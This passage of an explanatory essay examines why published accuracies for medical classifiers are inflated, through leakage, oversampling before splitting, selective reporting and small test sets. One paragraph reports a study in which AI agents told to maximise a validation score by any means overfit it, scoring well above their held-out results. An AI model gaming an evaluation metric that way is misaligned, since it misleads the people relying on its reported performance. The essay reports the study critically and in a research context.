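| Without the six urine markers | 95.6% |
| Without kidney-function, urine and blood-cell features | 89.2% |
| Creatinine and urine albumin only | 87.5% |
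| Seven features such as age, blood pressure and diabetes | 83.7% |

A classifier given only creatinine and albumin reaches just 87.5% accuracy, so the full classifier isn't just reapplying the clinical definition. Removing creatinine barely changes the accuracy, because failing kidneys also change the urine and lower hemoglobin, and the other columns record those effects. The last figure, 83.7%, is less than two points above the 82.0% that a classifier reached using only which values were missing.

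The healthy group makes the task even easier. Figueroa and colleagues noticed that none of the 150 people without kidney disease had high blood pressure, diabetes, coronary artery disease, anemia, swollen feet or a poor appetite. The file lists 147 people with high blood pressure, so all of them must have kidney disease. A rule that predicts "disease" for those 147 and "healthy" for everyone else is right for 297 of 400 people, or 74.3%. In a real clinic, many people with high blood pressure or diabetes have healthy kidneys, and a doctor would want help with those patients.

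### The gap of 15 points in the 2026 review

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 kidney studies and scored each for leakage, defined as the use of features from the diagnostic criteria, features closely tied to those, or measurements taken after the diagnosis. The 14 studies with high leakage scores had an average accuracy of 95.5%, and the five with low scores averaged 80.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points.

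The two groups studied different people, so the gap between 95% and 80% does not show how much leakage inflates accuracy, although Hossain and colleagues largely read it that way. All eight studies of the UCI kidney file are in the high group, including the tuned CatBoost paper with 98.75%. The low group used a US health survey, diabetes patients in Thailand, a community in Bangladesh and several hospitals in China. The Bangladeshi and Chinese data covered early or moderate stages of the disease, which are probably harder to recognise. Severity, class mix and the choice of healthy people differ between the groups, as do the features, and any of these could produce part of the gap.

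The grouping is also rough. One of the five low-scoring studies used a defining feature, the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, but scored 2, just under the cut-off.

The same review has a better-controlled comparison of four algorithms trained without and then with the suspect features. Adding the features raised accuracy by 1.25 to 7.5 points. All the results are multiples of 1.25, which fits a test set of 80 people, so the gains amount to one to six more people classified correctly. The algorithms scored 92.5% to 97.5% without the features, well above 80%, so adding the features could not have raised accuracy by 15 points.

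### Preprocessing before the split

Leakage can also occur when a researcher scales features, fills in missing values or selects features using the whole dataset before splitting it, because the test rows then influence the training data. The effect depends mostly on whether the step uses the diagnosis.

*Scaling* usually means subtracting a column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With 400 rows and an 80/20 split, the average over all rows typically differs from the average over the 320 training rows by

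σ × √(1/320 − 1/400) = 0.025σ,

where σ is the column's standard deviation. Every row shifts by the same small amount, and the diagnosis plays no part, so the effect on accuracy should be tiny. The same goes for filling blanks with an overall average.

Feature selection is riskier because it normally uses the diagnosis. If a dataset has 20 patients, half of them sick, and 5,000 yes-or-no features that are pure noise, each feature has a 0.6% chance of matching the diagnosis for at least 16 patients, so about 30 features will do so by luck. If the researcher picks those 30 using all 20 patients and then holds some patients out, each feature will still appear at least 80% accurate on average for the held-out patients. With 24 or 30 features and several hundred patients, such coincidences are far less likely.

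Yang and Zhao measured the combined effect on the kidney file. They fitted the filling, scaling, feature selection and principal component analysis (which condenses many columns into fewer) on all development rows before cross-validation, and compared the results with those from the correct order. The leak hardly changed accuracy averaged over algorithms (by between −0.16 and +0.29 points), but it changed the accuracy of individual combinations by between −0.87 and +1.43 points, and a different combination ranked first. Papers on this file often claim improvements smaller than 1.43 points.

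### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling before the data are split into training and test sets can distort accuracy far more. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a case from the rarer class, finds a similar case in the same class and creates a synthetic case between them. A synthetic case in the training set may then be nearly identical to a real patient's data in the test set. Some synthetic cases also end up in the test set, close to the training cases that produced them.

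In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) used random data to show the effect of applying SMOTE before the train-test split. They generated 10,000 points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. The test AUC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it. Balancing the classes adds about 8,000 synthetic positives to the 1,000 real ones, so when SMOTE came before the split, roughly eight in nine of the positive test cases were synthetic.

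They then examined a public dataset of electrical recordings from the wombs of 300 pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth early. Many papers had reported near-perfect predictions from it. The team rebuilt the methods of 11 papers that they suspected of oversampling before splitting the data. The rebuilt versions of the seven methods with reported AUCs reached 0.92 to 0.99 when oversampling came before the split. When it came after, the AUCs of all 11 methods fell to between 0.47 and 0.62, not far from guessing.

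Vandewiele and colleagues could not rebuild every method exactly, because some papers left out details. They filled those gaps with whatever choices gave the best results, so their choices are unlikely to explain why performance dropped sharply when they split the data before oversampling. The drop is fairly strong evidence that the published results came from oversampling before the split. Oversampling only the training data after the split did help a little, but the results remained far below the published ones.

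The effect should be smaller on the kidney file, where balancing the classes adds only 100 synthetic healthy people to the 150 real ones. The voice file is more vulnerable because balancing it would add 99 synthetic healthy recordings, all derived from 48 recordings of eight people, and it also has the problem of speakers who appear in both the training and test sets.

Leakage is common well beyond these datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that had found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total. These counts don't give an error rate, because the reviews covered fields where someone had already looked for errors. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-ran studies that predicted civil wars, and found that every claim of complex models beating logistic regression failed because of leakage. None of those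 errors was visible from reading the papers. If a paper on the kidney file doesn't give the order of its steps, a reader can't tell whether they were done correctly.

### One name for several files

Two papers that name the same dataset may have used different rows. In UCI's 400-row kidney file, for example, one healthy person's entries are shifted by a column, which puts the diagnosis in an extra column at the end. A researcher who discards rows with an invalid label, instead of repairing this one, will have 399 rows.

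Other people have since published their own cleaned copies. Brett's *Chronic kidney disease dataset* offers students a full version and a "clean" version of 158 rows, which omits the incomplete rows and codes disease as 1. Fanatirashidi's *Chronic Kidney Disease Dataset* (2025) also reduces the file to 158 rows, but codes disease as 0 and healthy as 1. Anyone who assumes that 1 means disease in this second copy will report sensitivity as specificity and vice versa. A test set made from a fifth of either 158-row copy has 32 people, so one error lowers accuracy by 3.1 percentage points.

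UCI also hosts a separate kidney dataset of 200 patients, on which Parreño and Anter (2026) report 100% accuracy in *Enhanced prediction of chronic kidney disease onset through machine learning techniques*. Their list of 28 features includes the estimated filtration rate, the stage of the disease and a column called "Affected", which records whether the patient has kidney disease. If "Affected" stayed in the training data, the classifier was given the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The size of the test set is also in doubt. Parreño and Anter say it had 32 people, but their other accuracies, 97.44% and 92.31%, fit 38 and 36 correct predictions out of 39.

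The breast cancer files cause similar confusion. "Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database" is the name of the original 699-row file, but *Advanced deep learning and transfer learning approaches for breast cancer classification* (Zhang, 2025) uses it for the 569-row diagnostic file, which has different features. The paper describes filling in 5% missing values and removing 15 duplicates, which left 554 rows.

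Those numbers don't match the file UCI describes, which has one row per patient and no missing values. *Evaluating the impact of machine learning platforms on cancer classification model performance* (Olowolayemo, Souag and Sirlantzis, 2024) also reports a check of the file that found no missing values. Zhang used a copy from the data-sharing site Kaggle that has an extra, empty column. That column may be the source of the missing values, but the duplicates remain unexplained.

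*Multi-Modal Decentralized Hybrid Learning for Early Parkinson's Detection Using Voice Biomarkers* (Alhawiti, 2025) reports 96.2% accuracy, but readers can't tell which recordings produced that figure. The abstract describes the Oxford file of 195 recordings from 31 people, while the methods section describes UCI's telemonitoring file of 5,875 recordings from 42 patients. Confusing the two files can change the task, because if all 42 patients have Parkinson's, the telemonitoring file contains no healthy people to distinguish them from.

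UCI has another dataset with a similar name, *Parkinson's Disease Classification* (Sakar, Serbes and colleagues, 2018), which contains 756 recordings from 252 people. Always predicting the majority class gives 74.6% accuracy on this dataset and 75.4% on the Oxford file, so readers would not notice a swap between the two even if they checked the baseline.

### Default settings in different programs

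An algorithm's name also doesn't specify everything needed to reproduce a result. Yang and Zhao tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 98.3% for XGBoost on the kidney file, although the original paper had left out some details. They got 96.8% in five-fold cross-validation and 100% on 120 held-out people. Both results are close to the published one, but the 3.2-point gap between them is larger than most of the improvements claimed for this file.

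Olowolayemo and colleagues compared three popular programs by running four algorithms in each on the diagnostic Wisconsin file, with almost all settings at their defaults and 80% of the rows used for training.

| Algorithm | scikit-learn | KNIME | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.6% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Decision tree | 93.0% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| Random forest | 94.7% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
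| Gradient boosting | 97.4% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, ranked first in scikit-learn and MATLAB but third in KNIME. Default settings differ between programs. For example, KNIME's random forest chooses its branches by a different criterion from scikit-learn's, so the team changed that setting to make the two match.

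But the programs were also tested on different patients. The published error counts imply 42 malignant cases in scikit-learn's test set, 43 in KNIME's and 39 in MATLAB's. The gradient boosting results from scikit-learn and KNIME differ by eight patients out of 114, a little over two standard errors if the test sets were independent. That is suggestive, but the difference could come from the software, the split or both.

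Olowolayemo and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of the program on accuracy (p = 0.005), but their test treated the four algorithms' results as independent evidence. Within each program, all four algorithms seem to have been tested on the same patients, so one hard test set would have lowered all four scores. The team could have isolated the effect of the software by saving a single train-test split and loading it into all three programs.

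## Reporting the best of many attempts

A researcher who gets a disappointing accuracy can change the data split, the cleaning or the settings and try again. If they report only the best attempt, the reported accuracy will usually be too high, even if each attempt was sound.

Suppose a classifier classifies 97% of all patients correctly, and each attempt tests it on 114 patients, a fifth of the diagnostic Wisconsin file. The chance of a perfect score is 0.97¹¹⁴, or 3.1%. The chance of at least one perfect score in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.031)^m.

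| Independent attempts | Chance that the best is 100% | Chance that the best is 99.1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 15% | 53% |
| 20 | 47% | 95% |
| 50 | 79% | over 99.9% |

After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 50%. A confidence interval for that score does not correct for the repeated attempts, because the formula is valid only if the researcher would have reported the result however it turned out.

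New splits of one file are not independent attempts, because they share patients. If, as before, every classifier gets the same patients wrong, classifiers with 97% accuracy will misclassify about 17 of the 569 patients in the file. A random test set of 114 contains none of those 17 in 2.1% of splits, so 20 splits produce at least one perfect score about 35% of the time. But the file may by chance contain more or fewer such patients, and that number is the same for everyone who downloads it. If it contains only 13, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 66%, and if it contains 21, the chance falls to 15%.

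### Where the choosing happens

The random seed is the easiest thing to choose. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) list 12 ways to inflate a model's performance, including picking the "best" seed, trying several methods of filling in missing values, and removing patients who are difficult to fit. They note that some researchers do these things in good faith, believing them to be standard practice, and that some of the practices are acceptable with proper validation. But a paper should always disclose how many models its authors fitted.

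A search over settings and features can involve far more attempts, because a program runs it automatically. Little and colleagues searched about a thousand combinations of voice measures, and a modern search can try many thousands. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias from selecting the best result grows with the number of candidate models. It also shows that the bias can build up over a series of choices, such as adding features one at a time, even if each choice contributes little. In some cases, this bias can be estimated efficiently.

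Many papers then compare several algorithms and print the highest accuracy in bold. That accuracy is also the best of several noisy estimates, although readers can at least see the others.

The last round of selection happens between papers. In *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016) point out that when researchers in a field try many methods on one public dataset and publish the impressive results, they are collectively doing the same thing as one researcher who tries many settings and reports the best. Their example is Alzheimer's disease, where most studies use brain scans from the same public collection. Because those studies share patients, they also share some of the chance variation, so a result that is too high can recur from one paper to the next.

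Mendelson and colleagues simulated this process with 264 combinations of features and algorithms. They repeatedly drew samples from the collection, picked the combination with the best cross-validated performance, and estimated how much of its lead was due to chance. Chance could plausibly explain a considerable part of the apparent improvement, often more than half, and the problem was worst in small samples.

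As a rough calculation, suppose that 20 methods each have a true accuracy of 97% and are cross-validated on all 569 patients in the diagnostic Wisconsin file. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the measured accuracies were independent, the highest would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Real methods tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.8 between the accuracies, the highest would still be about 0.6 points too high, or three patients, and with 100 methods it would be 0.8 points too high. Many of the improvements claimed on this file are no larger.

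### Tuning and reporting with the same score

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate for a method chosen in advance. If a researcher uses it to compare many settings and then reports the best score, the estimate is no longer fair, because the best setting probably scored higher than the others partly by luck on those particular patients.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used artificial data to show how this happens. They generated 1,000 samples of 64 cases and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps because further adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample.

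They then measured the bias on 13 public datasets, using a classifier with only two settings. In one procedure, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, called *nested cross-validation*, they tuned the settings again inside each fold, without using the cases held out for testing.

Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the three largest were on datasets with 200 or fewer training cases. The largest was on a breast cancer dataset (not one of the Wisconsin files), where the error rate was 26.3% with tuning on all the data and 27.5% with nested cross-validation. When Cawley and Talbot compared three algorithms fairly on the same dataset, the error rates were only 0.2 points apart. The biased procedure could therefore have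 lowered an author's reported error rate about five times as much as switching algorithms.

A biased procedure can rank methods wrongly even when every method goes through it. Cawley and Talbot tested this with another common shortcut, which tunes the settings on the first five splits and uses the median values for all the rest. The shortcut helped some algorithms more than others, and the difference between two of them was significant on five of the 13 datasets. It helped most when the tuning was least reliable, because it hid the bad settings that such tuning would normally produce. A method with many settings to adjust can therefore gain an advantage from the evaluation alone.

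A tuned classifier can be better than an untuned one even if its score is too high. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-analysed tuning runs from several large studies, leaving out those that offered almost no improvement. In about 60% of the runs, the final settings did at least as well on new data as any settings that had scored best earlier in the run. In about 10%, they did worse on new data than the first settings tried. Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets. They cite an experiment by Fabris and Freitas in which gaps between tuning scores and test scores were common on datasets with 1,000 or fewer cases, a size range that includes all four of the medical files.

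### Three thousand evaluations on the voice file

*Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids several common mistakes in its study of the Oxford voice recordings. It kept each person's recordings in a single fold, compared six search methods under the same conditions, and ran each method 20 times with different seeds. However, it still reports the best of many attempts.

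Each search chose from the 22 acoustic features and five types of classifier, which could also vote together, giving about 130 million possible combinations. A run could evaluate 3,000 of these, scoring each by five-fold cross-validation. The score gave 90% weight to *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 10% to using few features. The team then reported the best-scoring candidate's balanced accuracy from the same cross-validated predictions. They state that the search objective and the headline metric are "one and the same".

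The proposed method's balanced accuracy averaged 81.0% over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and its best run reached 85.8%. Yuan and colleagues use the mean in their main comparison, which is much better than reporting the best run. But each of the 20 figures already comes from a search through 3,000 candidates, and averaging them does not remove the bias that search introduces.

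They say that their results estimate accuracy for speakers who were not in the training data. No classifier was trained on the speakers in its own test fold, but the features and classifiers were chosen partly by how accurate they were on those speakers. The size of the resulting bias is unknown because no separate set of speakers was kept out of the whole search.

With only eight healthy people, luck can change the score substantially. Classifying all of one more healthy person's recordings correctly raises balanced accuracy by about 6 points, which is more than the best run's 4.8-point lead over the mean. The selected features also varied a great deal between runs. The average agreement between two runs was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The feature selected most often, a measure of irregular pitch, appeared in 75% of runs but not in the best one.

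The bias also affects the comparison between search methods. All six tried to maximise the same cross-validated score, so a method could do well by finding real patterns or by taking more advantage of chance variation in that score. An older method that combines two search algorithms had the highest mean, 81.5%, and its difference from the proposed method was not significant.

### Too many results just above round numbers

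Readers can rarely detect discarded attempts from a single paper, but they can sometimes detect them from the results of thousands of papers together. White and colleagues looked for evidence of them in PubMed, a database of medical research. Researchers often call an AUC above 0.7 "acceptable", above 0.8 "excellent" and above 0.9 "outstanding", although these thresholds have no scientific basis. If some authors re-analyse their data until they pass a threshold, there should be too many results just above it and too few just below.

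White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 abstracts and compared their distribution with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below those values, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest value from each abstract.

Journals could produce the same pattern by rejecting results below the thresholds. The team looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty, and found a similar pattern. This suggests that authors' choices are at least partly responsible, although those choices may include not submitting weak results to any journal.

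The study cannot show which results are inflated, or by how much. It covers only AUC values printed in abstracts, not accuracy. It would also miss much of the selection on the small public files, because researchers using them usually try to beat the best accuracy in the comparison table, and that target changes from paper to paper.

### Higher accuracy in smaller samples

Published studies with fewer patients often report higher accuracy, even though classifiers should do at least as well when they have more patients to learn from. In a 2026 review, *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, the four models with an AUC above 0.90 came from studies of 82 to 539 patients, while studies of 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found a correlation of −0.41 between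 sample size and accuracy in studies of established schizophrenia, and −0.59 in studies of first-episode psychosis after excluding one outlier.

Selection would explain why smaller studies report higher accuracy, because small samples give more variable results, so there are more extreme ones to choose from. Another possible explanation is that large studies often recruit a wider variety of patients, who may be harder to classify. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, a meta-analysis of depression studies, found the same relation with sample size but could not distinguish between the two explanations. It also searched unpublished work and found no sign of publication bias.

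*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* removed differences in recruitment by drawing small samples from one set of brain scans of 1,868 people, some with depression and some without. A classifier trained and tested on the full dataset was right 61% of the time. The highest accuracy was 95% in samples of 20 people and 75% in samples of 100. These figures come from the luckiest samples, which are also the most likely to lead to a paper. Large test sets prevented such inflated results, which could occur even with a large dataset if the test set was small.

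Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work backwards from published accuracies to what classifiers can really do. Their model for a study of n people is

accuracy = A + αn^β + error,

where A is the accuracy that methods would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so accuracy rises towards A as n grows. The error has an average above zero, to represent overfitting, and both its average and its spread shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The model then assumes that researchers publish only accuracies above some threshold. Saidi and colleagues estimated A for several brain disorders and compared three of the estimates with later, larger studies.

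| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The later accuracy falls inside the interval for two of the three disorders. For autism it is well below the interval, so the correction may have been too small, or the studies may have covered different patients. The method also cannot help with the Wisconsin or kidney files, because papers that use the same file have nearly the same sample size.

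### Large test sets that held up under heavy reuse

Repeated use of a test set is not always harmful, since the most popular benchmarks in machine learning have remained useful despite years of reuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost a decade of intense competition. They gathered new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and retested models from across that period.

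On the new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The later models' lead grew, with each point of improvement on the old test set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If that lead had come from luck on the old images, it should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old test sets was unlikely to explain the drop.

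Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found much the same in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. The two scores generally agreed closely, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions.

These results are good evidence that ordinary research does not overfit a large test set much, but they apply poorly to a test set of 114 patients. Among the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between the visible and hidden scores. One of the five had a non-random split. The other four had small test sets, with 90 cases in the visible part, 100 or 209 in the hidden part, or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these four as overfitting, since small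 test sets also make scores noisy, but they suggested 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against it.

The size of the differences between methods also matters. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from about 83% to 98% on the original test set, and the best one had a 95% confidence interval only half a point wide, so luck could not have moved a model far up that ranking. No method is clearly ahead on the diagnostic Wisconsin file, where the accuracies in Saleem and colleagues' review span less than four points and the confidence interval for 112 right answers out of 114 is almost six points wide. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) explains the difference mathematically, as the bias from picking the best of several models builds up while they are close together and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

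Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) also proved, in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, that a reused test set is harder to overfit when the task has many classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, but the medical files have two. For two classes, the worst possible bias after k attempts on n test cases grows in proportion to √(k/n), so it is about nine times as large with 114 cases as with 10,000. This worst case occurs only if someone deliberately exploits the scores, which ordinary researchers don't do.

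Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why repeated checking in ordinary research causes so little overfitting. They had AI agents develop models while checking their scores on a validation set of at least 5,000 cases. A new agent that had not seen the validation set could largely reproduce the results from a description of about 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A description that short can hold little detail about particular validation cases. When the team instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation scores were more than 10% better than scores on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

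They also tested a safeguard in which the agent learns only whether each new model beats the previous best. With 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation cases, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the final accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true value. The guarantee is conservative, but it weakens quickly as the number of cases falls. With 114 cases, the same formula gives a margin of 31 points.

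## Comparing accuracies taken from different papers

A comparison table invites readers to subtract one accuracy from another and credit the difference to the newer method. But other things also move an accuracy figure. The paper's protocol can raise or lower it, reporting the best of several attempts raises it, and luck in the test cases can push it either way. The gap between two published figures is therefore a sum:

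reported gap = difference between the methods + difference in protocol + difference in selection + difference in luck.

Only the first of the four terms is the improvement that a paper claims. The table gives only their sum, and nobody can work out the separate terms from that.

The other terms are often larger than the gaps in these tables. On the voice file, testing the same support vector machine differently changed its accuracy by 11 points. Reporting the best of 20 equally good methods on the diagnostic Wisconsin file can add about 0.6 points. With two separate test sets of 114 patients, luck typically contributes about two points. Any of these terms can be negative, so a better method tested under a stricter protocol may look worse than its predecessor.

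A reader can't correct for a difference in protocol by subtracting a fixed amount, because a change of protocol affects some methods more than others. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* repeated its whole benchmark on the same splits after experts corrected 15 of the 799 labels. Balanced accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average, but the change for individual methods ranged from −0.5 to +3.4 points.

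### Two errors apart, on different patients

Suppose one paper reports 113 right answers out of 114 (99.1%) on the diagnostic file and another reports 111 (97.4%). Assume that the protocols match and that neither team selected its result, which leaves only the methods and luck. If the test sets are separate random samples, the variances of the two accuracies add up, and the standard error of the gap is

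√(0.991 × 0.009/114 + 0.974 × 0.026/114) = 1.7 percentage points.

The gap is 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 5.2 points. The textbook formula for this interval is unreliable near 100%, as it is for a single accuracy. An interval built from the two Wilson intervals is wider, from −2.5 to 6.6 points. Both intervals include negative values, so the method with the higher score could easily be the worse one.

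Two papers that each split the same 569 patients at random will have some test patients in common, about 23 of the 114 on average. This makes the samples slightly less independent than the formula assumes, but most of the test patients differ.

### The same patients, case by case

If both methods are tested on the same 114 patients, a researcher can make a *paired comparison*, which compares the results patient by patient. The only informative patients are those whom one method classifies correctly and the other misclassifies, and the two accuracies do not determine how many of these there are. Here, the more accurate method made one error and the other made three, so there could be either two or four such patients.

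| Result for a patient | The single error is shared | The single error is not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods right | 111 | 110 |
| Only the more accurate method right | 2 | 3 |
| Only the less accurate method right | 0 | 1 |
| Both methods wrong | 1 | 0 |

*McNemar's test* treats each disagreement between two equally good methods as a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. It is 0.5 for two disagreements that go the same way and 0.625 for a 3–1 split, so neither result is evidence of a difference.

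For a method to be significantly better than another (p < 0.05), it must correctly classify at least six patients that the other gets wrong. The less accurate method scored 97.4% on 114 patients, so it made only three errors. Even a method with no errors could improve on it for only three patients, which gives a p-value of 0.25, so no method can be significantly better than it on this test set.

Pairing becomes useful with more patients. Suppose two methods score 98% and 96% on the same 500 patients, making 10 and 20 errors. The p-value for the difference depends on how many errors they share, which the accuracies don't show. If all 10 errors of the better method are among the other's 20, the disagreements split 10–0 and the p-value is 0.002. If the methods share no errors, the disagreements split 20–10 and the p-value is 0.10.

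Methods usually share many of their errors because some patients are hard for all of them. This is why the hazelnut methods tended to do better or worse on the same splits. When two methods' errors overlap, a test set with unusually many hard cases lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference.

A reader can sometimes use the printed results to work out the range of p-values a paired test could give. In Aziz's comparison on the diagnostic file, logistic regression made two errors on 143 patients and the random forest made six. The p-value is 0.125 if the forest also made both of logistic regression's errors (a 4–0 split in disagreements) and 0.29 if the models shared no errors (a 6–2 split). The 2.8-point gap is therefore not significant, whichever patients the errors fell on.

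To compare two methods exactly, a reader needs lists of the patients each method got wrong, which papers rarely publish. When the accuracies come from different papers, even these lists would help only with the few test patients the papers had in common.

### How many claims of improvement could be luck

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a claimed improvement might be due to chance. They took papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were mainly about classification and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image. Two researchers independently extracted the results from each paper.

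More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones and put the best results in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this claim with a significance test. In classification, the median lead of the best method over the second best was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

For each paper with enough detail, the team calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. They call this the probability of a false claim. The calculation needs the number of cases that only one method got right. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the test set has n cases, and both methods are right on a share c of them, then

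x₁ = n(p₁ − c) cases that only the first method got right

x₂ = n(p₂ − c) cases that only the second method got right.

The calculation is Bayesian. It first treats every mix of the four possible outcomes (both right, only the first, only the second, neither) as equally plausible, then updates this with the observed counts. This gives a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one, with parameters x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and n − x₁ − x₂ + 2. Christodoulou and colleagues drew many random values from it and counted how often the second method was at least as good. The probability they estimated can be calculated more simply as the chance of getting at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

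When one method gets 113 shared cases right and another gets 111, the cases that only one of them gets right split 2–0 or 3–1 in favor of the first. Even with the same patients, the same protocol and no selection, there would still be a real chance that the first method is no better. For a 2–0 split, that chance equals the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which is 12.5%. For a 3–1 split, it equals the probability of at least four heads in five tosses, which is 18.75%.

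These Bayesian percentages are lower than the p-values of 0.5 and 0.625 because a p-value is calculated by assuming that the methods are equally good, while the percentages depend on what seemed plausible beforehand. The starting assumption here gives a lot of weight to large differences between methods. Someone who expected two methods on a nearly solved dataset to be almost equal would get a probability closer to 50%.

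Papers do not usually report c, so the team assumed a value based on running five neural networks on 12 medical imaging tasks. Two networks were both right on a median of 67% of cases, with quartiles of 47% and 83%. Using this median, 86% of the classification papers had a probability of a false claim above 5%, and 58% had one above 30%. For segmentation papers, the shares were 53% and 25%. The team also estimated that supporting a one-point gain in accuracy takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, which is seven times the size of the whole diagnostic Wisconsin file.

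The assumed agreement is the weakest part of this calculation. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of cases, so the assumed 67% is impossible. Whenever the two accuracies averaged more than 83.5%, the team had to use the lowest possible value instead (79% in this example), which assumes that the methods never fail on the same image. Real methods share errors, so the calculation probably overstates the risk for accurate classifiers.

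With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim for those two methods would be 31% if they shared no errors, but 1.6% if the other method also made all 50 of the better method's errors. The estimate that this probability exceeds 30% in 58% of papers may therefore be too high. The result for the 5% threshold is less sensitive to shared errors, because in this example the probability stays above 5% unless the methods share at least 49 of those 50 errors. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with agreement of 47% and 83% and reached the same overall conclusion.

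The sample is also limited, because only 43 of the 126 classification papers reported accuracy for two methods on a separate test set of known size, and all came from one conference in one year. On the other hand, the formula accounts only for chance variation in the test cases, and not for selection, leakage or unequal tuning, which would make false claims more likely.

### A Parkinson's table, row by row

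Tables that combine results from different papers have further problems. Omodunbi and colleagues tested a combination of algorithms on nine people from the Oxford voice file. Their table, given below, compares their result with four earlier papers and a row for "typical studies".

| Row | Data | Validation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, 2025 | UCI Parkinson's | Subject-wise cross-validation | 84.7% |
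| Ali and colleagues, 2024 | Voice recordings | Subject-wise | 100% and 97.5% |
| Cantürk and Karabiber, 2016 | Several types of speech | One person held out at a time | 57.5% |
| Rusz and colleagues, 2021 | mPower smartphone recordings | Subject-wise | 82.4% |
| Suppa and colleagues, 2022 | Professional recordings | "Clinical validation" | 85.2% AUC |
| "Typical studies" | Various | Recording-wise | 95% or more |

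The new method's 84.7% is mislabelled. It is the accuracy on 59 held-out recordings. Cross-validation gave 89.2%, and accuracy counted by person instead of by recording was 77.8%. Because 45 of the held-out recordings came from people with Parkinson's, always answering "Parkinson's" would get 45 right, or 76.3%. The method got 50 right, five more.

The row for Ali and colleagues has two accuracies from different ways of dividing the data, 100% with one person held out at a time and 97.5% with k-fold cross-validation. Both are higher than the new method's. The row describes the data as "voice recordings", which does not identify the dataset.

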